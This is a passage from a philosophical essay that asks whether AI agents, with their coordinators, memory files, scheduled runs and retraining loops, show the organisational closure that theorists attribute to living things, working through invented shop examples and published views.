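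Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes these agents as autonomous but directed by OpenAI's mathematicians. Staff gave separate groups of agents different versions of the problem, some asking for a proof and others for a disproof. Later, staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group, and gave these to the agents in new prompts. OpenAI's account does not describe an agent in charge of the others.

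One episode shows the difference between a run and its output. Nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours solving a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. OpenAI's staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. If both efforts began together, the solution could have guided the Navier–Stokes work for at most about 38 hours. During that time the solution was a candidate constraint, but the work that produced it had already ended.

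OpenAI also moved the agents to a newer version of the model partway through, so no single set of weights lasted the whole effort. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on this problem, or roughly 13 million each. Unless the unreleased model could read far more text at once than current ones, most of what an agent wrote must have left its context before the end. The version of the problem that a group was working on is more likely to have lasted.

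### What remains between steps

A coordinator computes nothing between calls to the model. Its context, its plan, the scaffold's code and the weights remain, and the workers often use the same weights. The context grows, but the user's request and the code do not change, and neither does the plan between revisions. The constraint on the workers may therefore be these stored items, and "the coordinating run" may be a name for the activity of using them.

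Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service whose design relies on this separation. The service divides an agent into a session, which is a log of everything that has happened; a harness, which is the part of the scaffold that calls the model in a loop; and a sandbox, where the model can run code and edit files. At first all three shared one container, an isolated environment on a server. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* notes that in such a design, a run ends when its container fails. The newer design keeps the log outside the harness. If a sandbox fails, the harness passes the failure to the model as a tool error, and the model can try again in a new sandbox. If the harness crashes, a new one reads the log and resumes from the last recorded event, without needing anything from the old harness.

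Stored items can also divide up work without a coordinator. Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026) reports that Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a processor. The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, so the average session lasted less than three hours even if all 16 copies worked without a pause. According to Anthropic, each agent picked a different failing test to work on. This was easy while there were many separate tests, but the agents got stuck when they started compiling the Linux kernel, a single very large job.

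Osmani says in *Long-running Agents* that one can build a long-running agent in an evening with a short script and a file. The script repeatedly starts the model, and files such as task lists record what to do next. Such an agent may appear to work for days even though none of its runs lasts more than an hour.

### Is the continuing activity the stable thing?

Someone who thinks processes are more basic than things could object that a plan in a file doesn't start workers by itself. Something has to repeatedly read it, compare it with the latest reports, and act on it. A coordinator might keep its way of directing workers while its context changes, as a whirlpool keeps its shape while the water in it is replaced. Montévil and Mossio require only "some form of conservation" at the relevant time scale, and a steady pattern of activity could meet that requirement.

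However, a whirlpool disappears if the water stops, while a coordinator can stop on Friday and resume on Monday from what it has stored. Being able to resume does not make the coordinator's activity unnecessary, just as a frozen embryo's ability to resume development does not make its metabolism unimportant. A successful restart would show that the workers did not need that particular run to continue, because another run with the same stored items could take its place.

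One could test this by copying a coordinator's state halfway through a project, letting some copies continue without interruption, and replacing the others with new runs of the same model that receive only the saved plan. One would then compare the tasks they assign. The test requires several copies of each kind because token choice is partly random, so even uninterrupted copies will diverge. The restart matters only if the restarted copies differ from the uninterrupted ones more than the uninterrupted ones differ from each other.

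Such a difference would not yet support the activity as the explanation, because a plan omits much of the old context, such as a worker's warning that one courier's price list is unreliable. A third group of copies should therefore restart with the whole context.

| What the restarted copies receive | If they direct workers as the uninterrupted copies do | If they direct them differently |
|---|---|---|
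| The plan only | The plan is enough | Something is missing, perhaps other text from the context |
| The whole context | The stored text is enough | Something outside the text matters, such as timing or messages in transit |

The whole context is probably enough to restore a single coordinator, because the model's scores for the next token depend only on its weights and the context, and the restarted copy has both. Anthropic's recovery method relies on the same fact, although *Scaling Managed Agents* reports no comparison between interrupted and uninterrupted runs. The context has to be the one the coordinator had when it stopped. A session log may still contain an instruction that compaction removed from the context, and if the harness put it back, the new coordinator would have information that the old one lacked.

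Changing the plan file while the coordinator keeps running would also help. If the workers' tasks change to match, the file determines them. If they don't, the coordinator is probably using an older copy of the plan in its context.

The running activity is more plausibly a constraint in a large group. When thousands of agents exchange messages, an agent's next action may depend on which message arrives first, and the saved contexts might not record that order. But uninterrupted groups would also receive messages in different orders, so a restart would have to alter the group's work in some consistent way to be evidence that the activity is a constraint. Until somebody finds such an effect, the stored items are the better candidate for the constraint, and the inference runs use them.

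### Short runs on a schedule

Short inference runs can have a lasting effect if a scheduler, an ordinary program that starts other programs at set times, keeps starting new runs. A population of enzymes has a lasting effect in a similar way, as new enzymes replace old ones.

Suppose the shop has a table of 500 delivery prices. Couriers change their prices, so an entry stays correct for 100 days on average, and about five entries go wrong each day. (All the figures here are invented.) Every night, a ten-minute run compares the table with the couriers' websites and corrects each wrong entry with probability *p*. The number of wrong entries just before a run, W, settles where the corrections balance the new errors:

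*p*W = 5, so W = 5/*p*

If *p* is 0.8, about six entries are wrong at any time, and nearly 99 per cent of the table is correct. Without the runs, only 37 per cent of the entries would still be correct after 100 days.

Over one night, the run is a process that the weights and instructions constrain. Over 100 days, the nightly checking strongly affects how the table changes. If its effect also stays about the same from month to month, it meets both conditions for a constraint, even though no run lasts longer than ten minutes. The table's dependence on the checking is fast. If the checking continues unchanged for two years, its R is about 7.

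This works only if the effects of the runs stay statistically stable. A single missed night does little harm, because it leaves about five extra errors and the next run corrects most of them. A lasting decline in *p* is worse, and could happen if the runs rewrite their own notes badly or the provider replaces the model under the same name. If *p* fell to 0.1, W would rise towards 50.

Runs of one model are also less independent than enzyme molecules, because they share the same weights and usually the same instructions. Suppose the nightly run immediately corrects four-fifths of new errors but never recognises the rest, which involve foreign-currency prices. On the first night it does as well as a run with a *p* of 0.8. But about one uncorrected error accumulates each day, so after 100 days about 90 of the 500 entries are wrong, even though the run behaves the same way every night.

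Carlini deliberately made the agents in his compiler project differ in one respect. By default, each agent's quick check used a random 1 or 10 per cent of the tests. An agent always got the same sample, so it could tell exactly whether its latest change had broken something. The samples differed between machines, so together the agents covered all the files. The shop could vary its runs by having a different model check the prices once a week. If that model recognised foreign currencies, only about seven currency errors would build up between checks.

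## Where the time scales are separated, do the constraints also maintain one another?

Separated time scales are necessary for closure but not sufficient. Each constraint in a closed set must also depend directly on another member and have another member depend directly on it. A nightly run can keep a shop's price table correct for years, but the table does nothing to keep the nightly runs going. A ramp outlasts the sliding of a block by an even wider margin, and the sliding does nothing to maintain the ramp.

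To look for such a set, we list the parts of a system and draw an arrow from each part to whatever channels the process that produces or repairs it. Then we cross out every part that depends on no other part on the list, and every part that no other part depends on. Removing these may leave more parts that meet either condition, so we repeat until we can cross out nothing more. Any remaining parts have overall closure.

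### The dependency graph of an ordinary agent

For the online shop's agent, the list looks like this:

| Part | What it channels | What produces or maintains it | Is the producer inside the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The choice of each token | The developer's training program | No |
| Standing instructions | The course of each run | A person who wrote them months ago | No |
| Scaffold | The assembly of the context and the tool calls | Programmers | No |
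| Memory store | Later runs that read it | Earlier runs | Yes |
| Hardware | The currents that carry out every computation | Factories and technicians | No |

The memory store has arrows to the weights, the instructions, the scaffold and the hardware, because all four channel the runs that write the notes. It also has an arrow to itself, because older notes channel these runs too. The arrows from the other four parts all lead out of the agent, so we cross those parts out first. That leaves only the store on the list, and we have to cross it out as well.

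Even if a programmer had a language model write the scaffold, the shop's agent had no part in writing it. The hardware depends on the agent even less. Barandiaran and Almendros point out that the hardware's operations don't depend on what kind of processing is going on, or even on whether any is. Running an agent at best leaves the chips unchanged, unlike exercise, which strengthens a muscle.

### A file that depends on itself

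If the shop's agent keeps all its notes in a single file and rewrites it after every run, this week's version influences the run that writes next week's, so the file depends partly on itself. This is a causal loop but not closure, which requires dependence on another member of the set.

We could look for other members by counting each note separately. But if the agent only adds notes, each note depends on older ones and the oldest depends on none, so the notes don't form a ring. They could form one only if newer notes also helped to preserve or restore older ones.

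The structures that form spontaneously in flames and hurricanes are a physical counterpart. Mossio and Bich leave open whether such a structure maintains itself. They argue that even if it did, it would be a single constraint, whereas closure involves several constraints that make different contributions. They add that outside conditions would still largely determine what the structure does. Likewise, next week's version of the shop's file depends mostly on the weights, the instructions and whatever task the owner sets.

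They also explain why a loop may contribute nothing that a system needs. A river digs the bed that directs it, but the water cycle would exist even if rivers never changed their beds, because the slope of the ground does not come from the water cycle. Likewise, the shop's agent would keep running with an empty memory store. It would only waste some time rediscovering that the tests need the test database.

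### OpenLife's policy file and memory graph

The agents in OpenLife are better candidates, because they have several kinds of memory that feed into one another. The most promising pair is the POLICY file, which describes how to act, and the graph of short propositions that records what an agent has learned.

Masumori and colleagues describe POLICY as a distillation of the graph. Revising POLICY does not use up the graph, so the graph is a constraint on the revision. POLICY therefore depends directly on the graph.

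The graph depends less directly on POLICY. POLICY guides a session, and the agent writes about the session in its diary and other files. A separate process later extracts propositions from such files and adds them to the graph. The published description does not give POLICY a role in the extraction itself. On that account, POLICY is like the enzymes that make the building blocks for a ribosome, on which the ribosome depends only indirectly. POLICY and the graph therefore fail the strict test as a pair.

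If we add the files to the list, however, we get a ring of three:

| Part | Process it channels | Process that produces it | Constraint on that production |
|---|---|---|---|
| POLICY | A session | Revision of POLICY | The graph |
| Diary and other files | Extraction of propositions | A session | POLICY |
| The graph | Revision of POLICY | Extraction of propositions | Diary and other files |

The ring seems to have both slow and fast dependence, as every closed ring must. POLICY's dependence on the graph is slow, because a revision of POLICY draws on several episodes and so takes longer than the sessions that POLICY guides. The graph's dependence on the files is fast, because extracting propositions from a file probably takes minutes, much less time than the revision of POLICY that the graph guides.

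In principle, these three parts form a closed set, with outside support from the weights, the scaffold and the researchers' money. It is less clear that they need one another. If somebody deleted POLICY, the agent would still wake up, act and write its diary, guided by the weights and its other files, and the extraction would continue. The graph would end up with different propositions, but not obviously worse ones. An agent without a policy might even make more mistakes and so have more outcomes to record. POLICY would then affect the graph's contents, but the graph would not need it.

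If somebody deleted the graph instead, POLICY would stay the same, because a text file does not decay when the revisions stop. It would only become outdated as the agent's contacts and the websites it uses changed. Somebody could presumably also rebuild the graph from the same 82 agent files that the researchers used to build the one they tested.

Masumori and colleagues tried neither deletion. They tested how well the graph works for looking things up. They put 12 questions about the agent sami's memory to four retrieval methods and had a model rate the relevance of the answers from 0 to 3. Following the graph's links scored 2.53, giving the model an index of the whole memory scored 2.36, and two searches for similar text scored 2.00 and 1.83. The graph needed far fewer tokens per question than the index (721 versus 20,226), but with 12 questions the gap between 2.53 and 2.36 could easily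 be chance. These scores are no evidence that POLICY would get worse without the graph, or the graph without POLICY. How much POLICY affects the sessions is also uncertain, since the agent can ignore the revisions.

The loop extends a little beyond these three parts. One background process writes skills and scripts that an agent lacks, and prompts a person to supply whatever it cannot build, so some of the scaffold comes from inside the system. Masumori and colleagues still call the system only "a limited but operational self-reconstructive loop". They claim neither closure nor autopoiesis (a system's production of its own components), partly because the agents' money came from outside. On the theory of constraints, the source of the money matters less than the source of the rule that an agent without money dies. Every organism takes in energy from outside, but researchers wrote that rule,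 and nothing the agents do maintains it.

### Weights that last and notes that change

In the shop's agent, the runs do nothing to maintain the parts that best meet condition II. The weights easily outlast an ordinary task, but the task contributes nothing to them. The runs produce the notes, but a later run may drop or distort them when it rewrites the file. A cell's enzymes, by contrast, stay the same during a reaction, and the cell keeps making them.

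The theory allows fast activity to maintain a slow part, since the slowest constraint in any closed ring has to depend on something faster. This tension comes instead from the way software changes. Enzymes break down on their own, and newly produced ones replace them. Stored weights and notes hardly ever break down on their own, because the hardware preserves whatever bits it holds. A note usually changes because a model has rewritten it. The process that should maintain the notes is therefore also the main thing that damages them, while nothing similar happens to the weights.

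Training on a model's output brings the weights closer to forming a ring. Barandiaran and Almendros report that the developers of DeepSeek-R1 had a large model generate about 800,000 examples of reasoning to train smaller models. The large model's runs helped produce the small models' weights, but the small models' runs did not help produce the large model, so the dependence forms a chain rather than a ring.

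Cursor's retraining from live use does form a loop. Stored records of earlier runs direct the training without being used up, and the weights direct the runs that produce new records. If we count successive checkpoints as one constraint, as we count successive molecules of an enzyme, the weights and the records depend directly on each other. The weights depend on the records more slowly than the records depend on the weights, because retraining takes hours and a run takes minutes. But the weights do not wear out, and the last checkpoint would keep working as before if Cursor stopped the training, so retraining improves the weights rather than maintaining them.

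A designer could add the missing wear. Suppose the shop's agent has two notes:

- Note A says to run the shop's tests every Monday.
- Note B says to start the test database first, because the tests fail without it.

Suppose also that the scaffold deletes any note that no run has marked as useful in the past 30 days. Every Monday, note A triggers a run. The run uses note B and marks it as useful, and if the tests pass, it also marks note A. If somebody deletes note A, the Monday runs stop and the scaffold deletes note B within 30 days. If somebody deletes note B, the tests fail, no run marks note A, and the scaffold deletes note A within 30 days, unless a run works out the missing step itself.

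These two notes meet the definition of closure. Note A channels a weekly schedule and is renewed by a half-hour test, so its dependence is fast. Note B channels the test and is renewed by the schedule, so its dependence is slow. With the 30-day limit, R is at least 4 for note A over a week and at least 1,440 for note B over a test. Files can therefore maintain one another across separated time scales, and ordinary agents lack such rings because of how they are designed.

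Designers do not build such rings, and they have little reason to. The ring makes the agent more fragile, because losing either note soon means losing both. And unlike a cell, which cannot stop its enzymes from decaying, the owner can switch off the 30-day rule and make both notes permanent, so that neither needs the other.

### Verdicts on language models

Most philosophers and biologists who have compared language models with organisms conclude that the models lack this kind of organisation, but for different reasons.

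Barandiaran and Almendros deny that a model's activity produces or directly affects the model, which is true of an ordinary model's weights. However, they also say it is difficult to tell whether the system is the text passing through, the model's operations, or the hardware underneath. The system could also be an agent with a memory store, and the agent's runs do leave traces in that store.

In considering such additions, they compare a model to Leonard Shelby, the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to know what he is doing. They think well-made additions let a model partly escape its passive role but do not give it an identity or norms of its own. Yet their theory does not require metabolism at every level. They say a person's identity can also consist of a network of habits that sustains itself through what the person does. Whether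 an agent could have anything similar would then depend on how its stored parts support one another. Habits weaken when nobody acts on them, whereas ordinary notes do not. The notes under the 30-day rule are more like habits in this respect.

Jaeger argues that an organism builds its own constraints, whereas an algorithm's instructions and computing environment are fixed in advance. Agents that edit their own scaffold, however, can change their instructions. Jaeger also concedes that software can imitate self-production, for instance in formal systems whose operations rewrite the program's rules, though current AI does not work this way. In Jaeger's view, even software that did would be extremely unlikely to count as alive, because a simulation of an organism must remain incomplete and because computers keep programs separate from the hardware that runs them. Neither reason casts doubt on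 whether the software's parts could maintain one another. The fixed environment is more relevant to closure. An agent that edits its code still relies on an interpreter to run it, but an organism also relies on laws of physics that it did not make. The designers' detailed specifications are a more serious limit. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine's designers fixed the rules for choosing which versions have successors, and those rules strongly affect what the successors become.

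A related objection is that a model cannot sustain itself because it depends on machines and code that it does not make. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, replies that no known organism builds itself from scratch either. Humans need essential amino acids from their food and a mate to reproduce, and viruses need a host's whole metabolism. Hintze is defending a Darwinian definition of life, but the reply also applies to closure. Poliovirus, for example, uses the ribosomes of the cell it infects. Its RNA is the template for an enzyme that makes more of the RNA, so the two depend on each other, although neither could do anything without the cell. A system can therefore have closure while relying on machines it did not make. The shop's agent lacks closure because nothing it makes helps to produce or repair any of its other lasting parts.

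According to Mossio and Bich, closure is highly unlikely outside biology. They argue from chemistry that only a fairly complex network of molecules could direct flows of matter and energy to keep itself going, and that such a network would already be at the edge of biology. They know of no clear non-living example, apart from abstract theoretical and computational models.

A simulated enzyme does not catalyse anything, but a note in a memory store changes what the computer does next. This is a reason not to dismiss a ring of files as another such model. However, the hardware directs the energy, and the files do not produce the hardware. The disagreement is over whether a closed set must include the structures that direct the flow of energy. If it must, no ring of files will qualify, but if stored patterns can be constraints in their own right, some will.

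Mossio and Bich are more open to closure in ecosystems, which include organisms. A company that develops language models might be similar. Customers pay for the agent's work, the company uses the income to pay engineers, and they train the next model. But people do most of the maintenance in this cycle, and any closure would belong to the company, with the agent as one of its parts.

Soto-Astorga and Letelier make a different kind of argument in *Anticipation and Structural Coupling*. They call language models reactive because fixed or gradually updated parameters compute each future state from past ones. They call organisms anticipatory because an organism contains a model of its surroundings that runs faster than they change, and it acts on the model's predictions. In a cell, for example, signals travel in milliseconds to seconds, while the surroundings change over minutes to hours. The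 organism's actions also change the surroundings, as when early bacteria filled the atmosphere with oxygen, so the model has to select actions that lead to a world in which it still works. They conclude that artificial life would have to produce itself and construct its own world, and that a language model's world comes second-hand from people.

An agent seems to do some of this. It can test a change on a copy of the shop's code before any customer sees it, and it will later have to work with the code and notes it has altered. Soto-Astorga and Letelier would not accept this as anticipation. They hold that no computation is physically tied to its surroundings in the right way, because the same computation can run on any hardware. If that is correct, it applies equally to an agent whose parts all maintain one another, so finding such closure would not change their verdict.

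*A Matter of Time* takes the most open position. It defines autonomy as the internal regeneration of a system's own constraints while matter and energy pass through it, and includes artificial systems among the cases to investigate. An artefact's purpose usually comes from a user or designer, but López-Díaz and Gershenson do not think this alone can separate every organism from every possible machine. They delete relations one at a time from a diagram of a cell, which gives a range of weaker organisations to compare with other systems. One could use this method to say exactly which relations an agent has; in the shop's agent, for example, runs produce notes but not weights.

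Such a profile is more informative than a yes-or-no answer but easy to misread as a measure of progress. The two notes about the shop's tests have closure, while a ring of ten constraints with one link missing does not. *A Matter of Time* also warns against reading the order as a sequence of stages.

### Is closure too easy to achieve?

The two notes illustrate a general problem for the theory. Its supporters use closure to explain biological function. On their account, pumping blood is the heart's function because of what it contributes to the closed set. The philosopher Justin Garson objected in 2017 that such accounts count too many things as functions. In one of his examples, gas leaks into a laboratory and knocks out every scientist who comes to seal the leak. The leak prolongs itself, but nobody would say that this is its function. In another, a panic attack makes a person more nervous,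 which makes further attacks more likely.

Neither example meets the strict definition. The leak is a single constraint that prolongs itself, like the file that influences its own rewriting. Panic attacks lead to more attacks but do not build the heart, lungs and nerves that take part in them. Mossio and Alvaro Moreno compare such loops to billiard balls on a frictionless table, which keep one another moving without producing any balls.

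The two notes are harder to exclude. If they form a closed set, the theory implies that reminding the agent of the tests has the function of preserving the note about the database. The theory's supporters could add a condition, for example that the decay must have a physical cause or that the set must have more than a few members, but a critic could then look for an odd case that also meets it.

Another reply is to treat the theory of closure as a guide to building models rather than a definition. Its value then lies in the research that those models make possible. Sadi Carnot's ideal heat engine is similar in that it was never a plan for a real machine, but it helps engineers understand what limits real ones. A model that general will fit some unintended cases, and this is not a defect in the theory of closure, just as it is not one in Carnot's engine.

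Maël Montévil and the cancer researcher Ana Soto have used the theory in this way to model breast tissue grown in a gel of fibres. The cells exert forces on their neighbours and rearrange the fibres, which in turn affect how the cells are organised. The researchers can add or remove constraints to learn what each one contributes. The original paper also fits this reading, since Montévil and Mossio offer closure as an operational tool for marking the boundaries between interacting systems.

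Closure is informative as a modelling tool whether or not agents resemble organisms. A model of the two notes predicts that deleting note A will make note B disappear within 30 days, which nobody could tell from a list of the agent's files. The graph of the ordinary agent predicts that deleting the memory store will leave every other part intact. But this defence creates a problem for Mossio and Bich, who want closure to distinguish living things. If a closed pair of notes is an acceptable side effect of a general model, finding closure in an agent would be weak evidence that it resembles an organism. A lack of closure would still be evidence against the resemblance, provided that every organism has closure.
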